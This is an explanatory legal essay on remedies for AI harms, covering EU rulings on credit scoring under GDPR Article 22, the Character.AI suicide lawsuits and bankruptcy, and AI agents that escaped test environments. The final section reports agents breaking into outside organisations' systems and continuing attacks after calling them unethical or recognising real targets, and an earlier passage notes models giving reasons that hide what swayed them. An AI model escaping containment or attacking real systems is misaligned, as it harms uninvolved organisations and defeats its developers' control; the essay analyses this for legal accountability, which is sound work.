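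Article 15 also gives people subject to an automated decision the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. This right is useful only against a company that both made the automated decision and knows how it was made.

SCHUFA appeared to fall outside these rules because it only calculated the score. The lender might also fall outside them if an employee signed the refusal. If the rules did apply to the lender, it owed OQ an explanation that it could not give. Other laws offered her little help. Lenders are generally free to choose their customers, so contract law gave her no right to the loan, and an equality claim would have needed evidence about the factors that SCHUFA kept secret.

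### Why a score can be a decision

In December 2023 the CJEU held that Article 22 applies if three conditions are met:

1. There is a decision.
2. It is based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, the use of software to evaluate a person.
3. It has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The judges interpreted "decision" broadly. The GDPR's preamble mentions a decision "may include a measure", and they concluded that the word could cover a calculated probability that someone will pay. They dealt with the second condition in one paragraph, since everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling.

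The third condition depended on what lenders did with the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused consumers with low scores a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU therefore held that the score itself significantly affected the person. It ruled that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score and the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

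The phrase "draws strongly" comes from the Wiesbaden court's question, and the CJEU did not define it. Elsewhere the judges wrote that the score "plays a determining role". The German text is the authentic one because German was the language of the case. It uses *maßgeblich abhängt*, meaning roughly that the outcome depends decisively on the score, which sounds somewhat stricter than "draws strongly".

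Once the score counts as the decision, having a bank employee sign the refusal no longer takes the process outside Article 22. The employee's role matters only as evidence of how much the bank relies on the score. Boardman, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit bureau now has a duty to comply, not just the lender.

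The court reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as an automated decision, the bureau would not have to explain its scoring and the lender would be unable to. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. A regulator can therefore act on scoring without waiting for someone affected to complain.

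SCHUFA had also argued that the case was pointless because it had already deleted OQ's score. The CJEU answered that the national court decides whether it needs a ruling, and gave one. In Australia, the government similarly stalled the first Robodebt test case by cancelling the debt. The CJEU also held that courts must fully review a data protection authority's decision on a complaint, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that they should check only whether the authority had dealt with the complaint properly.

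### Did the court stretch the text?

Critics can make a serious case that the Court read "decision" too broadly in SCHUFA. In ordinary language, the bank makes the decision, using information from the credit bureau. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of an automated decision, and refusing credit is something a lender does. The GDPR also defines profiling separately, and Article 22 restricts decisions based on profiling, not profiling itself. If every influential profile counts as a decision, that distinction loses much of its point.

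The ruling also makes one company's legal position depend on what another does. SCHUFA may send the same score to two lenders and break the law only because of how one of them uses it, which SCHUFA may not know. The court could have left the duty with the lender and expected it to get the reasons from the bureau by contract, just as a manufacturer answers to customers for parts it has bought.

That alternative fits the wording better, but it would have left OQ dependent on a lender that had no reason of its own to demand SCHUFA's formula. EU courts interpret a rule by its context and purpose as well as its wording, so the court's method was standard, though the result was bold. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the Advocate General, the court's independent adviser, had reached the same conclusion. The criticism about legal certainty is harder to answer, because the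 court gave credit bureaus no way to know in advance how heavily a lender can rely on a score before the rule applies.

### Three users of the same score

Suppose a bureau sells its score to a bank, a phone company and a housing company. Each has 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 have a low score.

The bank refuses 198 of the 200, or 99%. This is almost exactly the situation in the Wiesbaden court's findings, so the score is an automated decision even if an employee reads every file. The bank might object that its employees review the files carefully and agree with the score, which the high refusal rate alone does not disprove. A regulator could test whether the review is real by giving the employees some files with deliberately false low scores and checking whether they approve those applicants.

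The phone company refuses 120 of its 200 low scorers (60%) and 80 of the other 800 applicants (10%). Because 60% is far from "almost all cases", a court might well find that the company does not draw strongly on the score. But at a 10% rate, the company would have refused only 20 of the low scorers. Assuming the two groups are otherwise alike, it refused about 100 of the 120 because of their scores, which were as decisive for them as for the bank's customers.

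The answer should depend on how the other 80 low scorers got their contracts. If employees looked at their circumstances and overruled the score, people are making the decisions and Article 22 probably does not apply. If the phone company's software accepted them because they had paid a deposit, no human was involved, and the company would be making automated decisions of its own regardless of how much the score counted.

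The housing company gives each applicant up to 50 points for the score and up to 50 for an interview, and offers a flat to anyone with at least 60. An applicant with 30 points from the score needs 30 from the interview and has a real chance of getting them. An applicant with 8 would need 52, which is impossible, so the score determines the outcome before the interview begins. The same procedure could therefore be an automated decision for one applicant and a human one for another. If the company interviewed only people with good scores, the score alone would determine the outcome for everyone else.

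An applicant cannot see any of these numbers. The GDPR requires a company to be able to show that it complies with data protection principles, and a court could use this to make the company prove how it treats scores. Otherwise, OQ would need her lender's statistics to enforce her right.

### What the company must explain

The SCHUFA ruling left open how much a credit bureau has to reveal. The CJEU answered that question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because a credit bureau's automated assessment found that she could not afford it. The bureau, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. The score it gave her suggested very good credit.

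The Austrian data protection authority ordered the bureau to explain itself, and in October 2019 a federal court found that the bureau had broken the law. After that judgment became final, CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce it. The city refused because it considered that the bureau had done enough, although the bureau had provided nothing new since the judgment. CK sued again, and that court referred the case to the CJEU. More than five years after the 2019 judgment, she was still trying to find out why she had been refused a €10 contract.

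The CJEU held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how the software reached its result about them. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles the company actually applied and make clear which of the person's data it used. It must also be short and easy to understand, so a company cannot just hand over a formula or describe every step. The company also cannot refuse because the system is too complicated.

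The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose a bureau starts everyone at 100 points, adds 4 for each month at the current address and subtracts 25 for each recent loan enquiry. Lenders require 120. A woman who moved ten months ago and has made two enquiries gets

100 + (10 × 4) − (2 × 25) = 90

With one fewer enquiry she would have scored 115 and still failed, but with none she would have scored 140 and passed. She would also have passed, with 122, if she had lived at her address for eight more months.

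She learns much more from this than from "equal weighting", and she can check whether both enquiries were really hers. A bureau could truthfully mention only the enquiries and leave out the address, which she might have objected to, but the requirement to show which data it used should prevent that. The right to an explanation is mainly a means of individual redress. Even a complete explanation would not show her whether the address rule mostly harms people from one ethnic group, because that requires data about other applicants.

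### Trade secrets and the judge

The bureau had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal one. The CJEU rejected this blanket rule. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

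Under the Austrian rule, a company could end the matter by claiming a trade secret. Now a company that makes this claim must show its formula to an official who can test it. The authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy, so a bureau does not risk handing its formula to competitors. The Hague court had no such access to SyRI and could only rule against the state for not disclosing how the system worked.

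The person still has to trust someone else to interpret the formula, and few judges can do so without help. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought that CK needed the formula, the values assigned to her and a list of scores for the six months before and after hers to check that the bureau's account was true. The CJEU did not require the bureau to give CK the formula, and it left the court to assess disputed material. A regulator that receives thousands of such disputes would need many experts.

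### Responses in Austria and Germany

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the SCHUFA ruling beyond credit and private companies within two weeks, in a case about the public employment service. The service had developed a program to sort job seekers into groups by their predicted chances of finding work, and a lower court had allowed it because advisers made the final decision. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court held that this reason was not sufficient and sent the case back for the lower court to examine how far the program's result determined what the advisers did.

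The SCHUFA case returned to the court in Wiesbaden, Germany. According to the law firm Michalsons, the court had to decide whether a German exemption permits credit scoring based solely on an automated decision. The possible exemption was section 31 of the federal data protection act, which sets conditions for scores, such as using a scientifically recognised method and not relying on addresses alone. The judges doubted that section 31 was sufficient, because it regulates how a score is used and not how it is calculated. If section 31 does not qualify and no other exception applies, SCHUFA's scoring is illegal when lenders rely on it heavily. The Hesse commissioner had rejected OQ's complaint in 2020 because there was no evidence that SCHUFA had broken section 31.

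The federal government tried to replace the section in February 2024. Its bill would have allowed credit scoring under Article 22 but banned the use of addresses, names, payments into and out of bank accounts, and data from social networks. It would also have required bureaus to tell people, on request, which criteria most influenced their score. The coalition then collapsed, and the bill lapsed when parliament's term ended early, in 2025.

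### The proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would reword Article 22 so that a company may make automated decisions "only where" one of the exceptions applies. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The two are nearly equivalent in logic, since both forbid everything outside the list. The larger change is to the contract exception, because an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it just as well.

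Member state governments, who negotiate in the Council, first appeared to drop the rewording, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The preamble of a June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), restores the statement that people have a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but keeps the Commission's broad reading of "necessary". It adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

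The governments agreed their position on 21 October. Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Parliament's draft report from June largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions that its civil liberties committee had proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). So in December 2026 Article 22 remains in force as the CJEU interpreted it.

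The broad reading of "necessary" would not change the definition of a decision, so SCHUFA's scores would still fall under Article 22. But bureaus and lenders might no longer need a national law like section 31, because they could argue that the contract exception covers them. People would keep the right to ask for a human review. Much of the enforcement would then shift from regulators, who can act on a prohibition before anyone complains, to applicants who have already been refused a contract.

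### When a general-purpose model makes the recommendation

Many companies now ask a general-purpose AI model for a recommendation instead of buying a score. Suppose a recruitment firm (the deployer) gives a model a job application and asks whether to reject it, and a manager nearly always follows the answer. The company that built the model (the provider) usually handles the data only on the deployer's instructions. Under the GDPR, the provider is then a processor, and the deployer is the controller, which is responsible for the decision.

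If the court's reasoning carries over, the recommendation is an automated decision even if a manager approves it. The deployer is responsible for that decision because it chose the question and runs the process. In principle, this is clearer than in SCHUFA, where each company could blame the other. In practice, the deployer, like the lender in SCHUFA, has an answer but does not know how it was reached. The provider may not know either. SCHUFA could have chosen to explain its score, but a model with billions of parameters contains no list of factors and weights.

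Asking the model for its reasons is not a reliable way to explain the procedure actually applied, as the CJEU requires. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) showed that models can be swayed by a feature of the prompt, such as the correct answer always being option A in the examples, and then give plausible reasons that never mention it.

The deployer can instead test the model as the court suggested. It could run the application 200 times as it stands and 200 times without the two-year gap in employment. If the model recommends rejection in 180 runs with the gap and 60 without it, the deployer can tell the applicant that the gap made a large difference. The test covers only the facts that somebody thinks of changing, and it fails if the provider has replaced the model since the decision. A deployer would therefore need a contract that keeps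 the old version available, or at least detailed records from the time of the decision.

A third company might build a hiring score on top of the model and sell it to employers. That company would be in the same position as SCHUFA, and Article 22 would apply to it if employers draw strongly on its scores. The SCHUFA ruling closed the gap by placing the duty on the company that calculates the score, which could also explain it. The seller of the hiring score would have the same duty but would depend on the model's provider for most of the explanation. The Council's June draft would make processors partly responsible for building data protection into their services, but its preamble leaves the controller solely responsible for the purpose and means of the processing. Nothing in the draft would require a provider to help explain an individual rejection.

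## Character.AI, where the company went bankrupt before the claims were settled

Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated decisions, so it offers little to someone harmed by a conversation with a chatbot. Character.AI is a website and app where people talk to AI characters that other users have created. A user writes a description of a film hero, a friend or a therapist, and a language model produces the character's replies. Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company, Character Technologies, in 2021. By 2026 the app had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of two hours a day on it. The chief executive gave these figures in a sworn declaration to a bankruptcy court (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*).

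Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had agreed to settle the best-known injury cases nine months earlier, so the bankruptcy mainly affects later claims and people who have not yet sued.

### The deaths and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the company had designed the app to make children dependent on it, and that it had failed to warn parents or respond properly when her son wrote about suicide. Families in Texas, Colorado and New York also sued, some over deaths and others over self-harm.

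The defendants denied liability, and no court has decided whether the app caused any of these deaths. Causation would have been difficult to prove because American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the link between someone's carelessness and a death, though many make exceptions when the death was foreseeable. In late 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats.

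### Is a chatbot a product or speech?

Under American product liability law, the maker of a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes, even if the maker was not careless. Courts have mostly applied this rule to physical goods. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopaedia and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court rejected their claim against the publisher because the ideas in a book are not a product, but it suggested that software might be one if it failed to work as designed. A chatbot is software with design features such as age checks and warnings, but its output is words, like a book's, so it is unclear whether it counts as a product. The European Union removed this doubt for its own courts with a 2024 directive that lists software as a product.

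The First Amendment to the US constitution protects free speech, including by limiting the damages courts can award. American courts have dismissed lawsuits by parents who blamed a suicide on an Ozzy Osbourne song or the game Dungeons & Dragons. A chatbot company can argue that its characters' replies deserve the same protection.

Another possible defence is section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provides. This defence fits a discussion forum better than a chatbot, because the company's own model writes the chatbot's replies. But users write the characters' descriptions, so a company could argue that some of the content comes from users. Character Technologies did not use this defence when it first asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case.

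Consumer protection law bans deceptive and unfair business practices. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission do most of the enforcement. Pennsylvania sued the company in May 2026 over a character that presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist, and Kentucky has also sued. States can ask a court to stop a practice and impose penalties, but the penalties normally go to the state, not to an injured child.

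### The May 2025 ruling and the settlements

In May 2025 the federal judge Anne Conway let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead after the defendants asked her to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's account is true and considers whether it would amount to a legal wrong.

Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. On free speech, the judge found that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". Conway left open for later in the case whether the output is speech, and accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. The judge also let Garcia pursue Google on the theories that it had supplied a component and had knowingly helped the company.

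Design and ideas may be hard to separate. Suppose a parent complains that a character continued a romantic exchange with a 14-year-old. A rule blocking such replies to minors would be a design feature, so its absence could be a defect. But the software can apply the rule only by examining what the words mean, so the company would argue that the court was regulating speech.

The case never reached an appeals court, which could have resolved the matter. In January 2026, court filings showed that the company, its founders and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the agreements covered multiple lawsuits over self-harm and suicide. The terms are private. The settlements gave those families individual redress, but other claimants have only one trial judge's preliminary ruling,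 which does not bind other judges.

Garcia's trial was due in November 2026. If the family had refused to settle, the bankruptcy would have frozen its case against the company a month before trial.

### What bankruptcy does to an injury claim

Character Technologies filed for US Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. Its August revenue was $5.3 million, but it was losing $8–9 million a month. In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its high costs, potential liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators.

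The lawsuits also put off potential buyers. An investment bank approached about 28 of them from August 2025, and the feedback was that "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great", according to a sworn declaration described in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026).

The bankruptcy filing automatically bars anyone from starting or continuing a lawsuit against the company over earlier harm, or from collecting on a judgment. This bar does not normally protect other defendants, such as the founders or Google. It also has an exception for governments enforcing laws that protect the public, so Pennsylvania could still ask a court to ban a practice or set a penalty, but it could not collect the penalty outside the bankruptcy.

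After a company goes bankrupt, an injured person must file a claim with the bankruptcy court by a deadline. Character.AI told the court that it did not consider its 163 million current and past users to be creditors, and that even emailing them would cost too much. It planned to tell them about the case through its blog and links in the app (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*).

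Most of those users have no claim. But a parent who has not yet connected a child's injury with the app may learn of the deadline only by reading the company's blog. A 2010 appeals ruling that applies in Delaware held, in an asbestos case, that a claim can exist from the time of exposure, even if the illness appears years later. If courts treat harm from chatbots the same way, a child who used the app before October 2026 could have a bankruptcy claim before anyone notices an injury.

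Creditors then receive money in a fixed order:

1. Lenders with security over particular assets, up to the value of those assets.
2. The costs of the bankruptcy, including lawyers and the bills for running the business after the filing.
3. Debts that Congress has favoured, such as recent wages and some taxes.
4. Ordinary creditors, including suppliers and people whom the company injured.
5. Shareholders.

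In bankruptcy, creditors of the same rank share what is left in proportion to their claims. Congress has given some priority to people injured by drunk drivers, but not to people injured by defective products.

The company is also selling its assets, and the court's sale notice, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), describes the sale as "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". The buyer gets the app without the old lawsuits, and the injured person's claim moves to the sale money. This rule exists because buyers pay more when they don't inherit lawsuits, which benefits all the creditors.

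Courts do not always enforce such terms. After General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, the new company that bought its assets argued that the sale protected it from claims over faulty ignition switches. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that many of the car owners could still sue, because the old company had known about the fault and had not told them before the sale. Delaware is outside that court's jurisdiction, but someone who never saw the Character.AI blog posts could make a similar argument.

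### How much money is left

Character.AI had about $59.4 million in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*). Disney has agreed to pay $20 million to license some of the company's technology, and had paid $7.5 million of that before the bankruptcy filing. The buyer of the app is offering $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International (2026). The company's cash, the buyer's offer and the $12.5 million Disney still owes add up to about $97 million. Losses at the old rate until the end of December would reduce this to roughly $75 million.

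Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debt at more than $50 million. The estate is therefore far from empty, but the debt figure may leave out lawsuits whose value no court has set. If A is the money available, P the sum owed to higher-ranking creditors and U the total of ordinary claims, each ordinary creditor receives the share

(A − P) / U

up to a maximum of 100%. Suppose that A is $75 million, P is $15 million and ordinary business debts are $50 million. If injury claims come to $30 million, the share is 60/80, or 75%. If they come to $250 million, it is 60/300, or 20%. A family with a $5 million claim would receive $3.75 million in the first case and $1 million in the second.

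A few large awards could make that difference. In 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a single fatal crash, although $200 million of this was punitive damages, which rank below ordinary claims when a company is liquidated. Insolvency breaks the remedy chain at the power to repair. The family may have a valid claim against a liable company, but the court can distribute only what the company has left.

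### The sale of users' chats

The company's data are among its most valuable assets. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed on 13 November 2026, made a $10 million opening offer for the app and its user accounts. According to Dupré, the company tried to keep secret who was backing the buyer, but the judge required it to disclose this. The backer is Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that the data included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors. *Character.AI Chat Sale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the files also contain IP addresses and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. The states said the company had promised in its privacy policy not to sell personal information. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's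 user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an earlier standard sale contract left out all nine conditions the states had asked for.

Under bankruptcy law, if a company's privacy policy forbids selling customers' personal data, the court can approve a sale only after holding a hearing and finding that it would not break other laws. An independent privacy ombudsman can advise the judge. Congress added this rule in 2005, after the online toy shop Toysmart tried to sell its customer list.

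The auction took place on 1 December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. It said this was not a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner would run the app and users would keep their accounts. It also said that no accounts of users under 18 would be transferred. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

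Leaving out the minors' accounts meets the states' strongest objection, but only for children who gave their real age. It may also weaken injured families' claims, because the chat logs are often their main evidence. If the old company closes and deletes the minors' chats, parents who have not yet sued could lose that evidence.

Injured people share in the proceeds, so they gain when a bidder pays more for the accounts. Strict conditions on the data would protect the privacy of millions of users but could also lower the price, leaving less for the few with injury claims. The attorneys general represent the public, but no committee represented ordinary creditors when the company filed for bankruptcy.

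### Who else might pay

A liability insurer could be the best source of money. A policy can pay an injured person directly, outside the ranking of creditors, and bankruptcy courts often let a lawsuit continue when the claimant seeks only the insurance money. But a policy has a limit and may exclude the type of harm. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. According to Bot Mutiny, the company's first filings did not explain how the lawsuits would be treated.

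The founders do not owe the company's debts merely because they founded it. A claimant would have to show that they personally did something wrong. The founders had also contested whether a Florida court had authority over them. The bankruptcy does not protect them from such a claim. In the 2024 case over the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy plan cannot cancel claims against people who are not themselves bankrupt unless the claimants agree.

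Investors in a bankrupt company normally lose only the money they put in. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, led a $150 million investment in 2023 that valued Character.AI at $1 billion. In August 2024 Google hired both founders and took a non-exclusive licence to the company's technology. The Wall Street Journal put the price at $2.7 billion, and press reports said that much of it went to buying out shareholders. The $2.7 billion is about 36 times the $75 million that might now remain for creditors.

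A bankrupt company can sometimes recover past payments to shareholders if those payments left it unable to pay its debts. Federal law covers payments made within two years before the filing, which just excludes the 2024 deal, but Delaware law generally covers four years. A claim would still be difficult because the company operated for two years after the deal. The company, not the families, would also hold the right to sue. Disney is buying certain claims that the company holds, but the announcement does not identify them.

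Google is the defendant with the most money. Its lawyers argued that it and Character Technologies were separate companies, and the settlements did not resolve that dispute. A new claimant could use the theories Conway allowed, but would have to prove what Google supplied and what it knew.

Disney's agreement was similar to Google's. Disney also took a non-exclusive licence, and it hired the chief executive and 66 of the company's 86 employees before or around the time of the bankruptcy. A company that merges with another or continues its business can inherit its liabilities, but one that licenses the technology and hires the staff usually does not. Such agreements are also faster than a takeover and may attract less scrutiny from competition regulators, so their form does not prove that Google or Disney wanted to avoid injury claims.

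### Ordinary insolvency or a missing duty to insure

One argument is that AI companies need no special treatment in bankruptcy. Companies in every industry fail while they owe people money, and bankruptcy law treats an AI company like any other. Character Technologies spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, and would probably have run short of money even if no one had sued it. The automatic halt to lawsuits also stops the first person to win in court from taking everything and leaving nothing for a family whose case comes later.

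Most American states require drivers to insure their cars, but no law required Character Technologies to carry liability insurance when it released its app to the public in 2022. A software company can reach millions of children without the factories, shops and bank loans that usually leave a growing company with assets for creditors to claim.

In a 1986 article, the economist Steven Shavell showed that a company has too little reason to prevent a harm larger than its assets, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a $500 million harm from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents an expected loss of $2.5 million, so it is worth the cost. But a company with $60 million in assets reduces its own expected loss by only $0.3 million, so on average it saves money by skipping the measure.

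The ranking of creditors in this case is ordinary, and the families who settled early may have been paid in full. The stronger complaint is that the app's number of users grew much faster than the money available to compensate people it might injure. Compulsory insurance would address that, though insurers with no record of chatbot injuries might have charged too little or refused to cover the company. An insurer that did cover it would have had reason to ask about age checks in 2022, three years before the company stopped open-ended chats with minors.

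## AI agents that broke into outside systems during tests

Unlike the families who sued Character.AI, whose children used its app, some victims of AI agents have no connection with the developer. In July 2026 the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had left their test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. Hacking is a crime in most countries, and a hacked company can also turn to negligence law, data protection law and the European Union's AI Act. Most of these laws require either that a person meant to break in or that the hack caused physical damage, which is rare.

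### Which organisations the agents reached

OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it before it knew whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI disclosed its role about a week later. OpenAI (2026) added in updates to its statement that its models had also used four accounts on four other services, and that it was informing the services' owners. Fortune (2026) reported that another technology company, Modal Labs, had also described access by OpenAI's agent.

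California sued OpenAI in November, and Stanciuc (2026) summarises the state's complaint in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. It has warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems, and some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. In July, OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the activity, but according to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. Both accounts could be true if the team had seen something odd without connecting it to Hugging Face.

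After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its agents had hacked three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It began notifying them on 27 July and was still trying to contact the third three days later. The two it reached had not noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April. At one organisation, the agents had reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, code from a Claude model ran on 15 outside systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Anthropic did not say who owned the other 14.

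Both companies said they were helping the victims to investigate, and OpenAI told the vendor about the software flaws its models had found, but neither company offered money in its statement. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI for $100 million, but according to eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*, the money would pay for cyber defence work across the platform's community.

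California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. An organisation that does not detect a break-in by an AI agent may therefore learn of it only if the developer chooses to disclose it.

### Kessler, an invented victim

Suppose an American developer's agent leaves a test and enters a server at Kessler, an invented firm of 12 people in Leipzig that sells tickets for small theatres. The staff find an unknown intruder and take the service offline for eight days. Kessler loses €160,000 in fees and pays technicians €40,000, a total loss of €200,000. Two months later the developer writes to apologise. Unlike most hacking victims, Kessler now knows whose agent broke in, and the developer is rich and admits the facts.

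### Why hacking offences may not apply

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to gain access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised. A 2013 EU directive tells member states to punish intentional access, as German law does. A prosecutor in Kessler's case would have to find a human at the developer who meant the agent to enter somebody else's system. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks that what OpenAI described would probably have broken the CFAA if a human had done it, but no individual directed the activity. *The Hugging Face Breach*, a note by the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, stresses that OpenAI was testing its models' general ability inside an isolated environment, not whether they could breach a third party.

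The closest precedent is the Morris worm. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program to expose weaknesses in computer security. It spread much further than he had planned and crashed computers across the United States. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access but not that he intended the damage. The ruling is of limited help to a prosecutor here, because Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas the two AI companies meant their agents to stay inside the tests.

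Prosecutors might still argue that a company knew enough. According to a complaint by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a legal nonprofit, OpenAI took a compromised part of its test system offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later, and the agents entered Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). American courts sometimes treat being nearly certain of a fact, or deliberately avoiding the facts, as knowledge. But a developer that continues testing when it knows an escape is possible is normally reckless, and recklessness about access does not satisfy the CFAA.

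The agents' records contain evidence of something like knowledge. According to LASST's complaint, which cites the research nonprofit METR, some OpenAI agents described their conduct in their reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". Anthropic found that its Claude Opus 4.7 model kept attacking after recognising that a target was real. If an employee had written such things during a hack, a court could often attribute the employee's intent to the company, but no such rule exists for software. The EU directive makes a company liable when poor supervision allows an offence for the company's benefit, but only if "a person under its authority" commits the offence.

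Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the British act and asks whether it should be an offence to release a dangerous system negligently or recklessly. A recklessness offence would fit these facts much better. But it would expose individual researchers to prosecution for tests that developers run partly to learn how to contain their models. It could also discourage voluntary searches for past escapes, such as the one in which Anthropic found its three incidents.

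### The civil claim under American hacking law

Section 1030(g) of the CFAA lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator within two years. The act counts the cost of responding to an intrusion and revenue lost through an interruption of service as loss. All of Kessler's €200,000 falls into these categories, and it is far above the act's usual $5,000 minimum. The act can also protect a computer abroad if its use affects American commerce.

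Kessler must still prove a violation, which again means proving that someone intended the intrusion. A sentence Congress added to section 1030(g) in 2001 also bars claims for the "negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". Kessler's most natural complaint, that the developer built the agent or its test environment badly, is close to that wording. Kessler's lawyer could reply that the complaint is about how the developer ran a test, not how it designed a product. Even if a judge agreed, Kessler would still have to prove intent.

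California's own hacking law is wider. It covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone to access it, and it has no exclusion for negligent design. Since January 2026, another Californian law has barred defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST relies on this law in seeking to hold OpenAI responsible for its agents. But a claimant must still prove the elements of the wrong, including that the developer acted knowingly. Courts have not yet decided whether a developer that restarts its tests after an escape knowingly causes the next one.

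### Carelessness that costs only money

A negligence claim does not require proof of intent, and there may be good evidence of carelessness. Anthropic accepted that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. It blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environment, so a claimant might have to sue both companies.

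Kessler's claim is difficult because it lost only money. The English case *Spartan Steel* (1973) shows how many legal systems limit such claims. Builders carelessly cut the power cable to a steel factory. The Court of Appeal let the factory recover £368 for the metal that the power cut spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on it, but not £1,767 for four more batches that it could not make while the power was off. Kessler's loss from eight days offline is like the loss on those four batches.

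| Law | Financial loss without physical damage | Kessler's prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The civil code protects listed rights such as health and property, and money alone is not among them | Poor, unless the agent deleted or altered data and the court treats this as damage to property |
| England | A claimant can recover mainly where the defendant took on responsibility towards it | Poor |
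| California | Developers owe strangers no general duty; the state's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that lost customers after a 2015 gas leak | Poor |
| France | A claimant can recover if the defendant's fault directly caused a certain loss | Fair |

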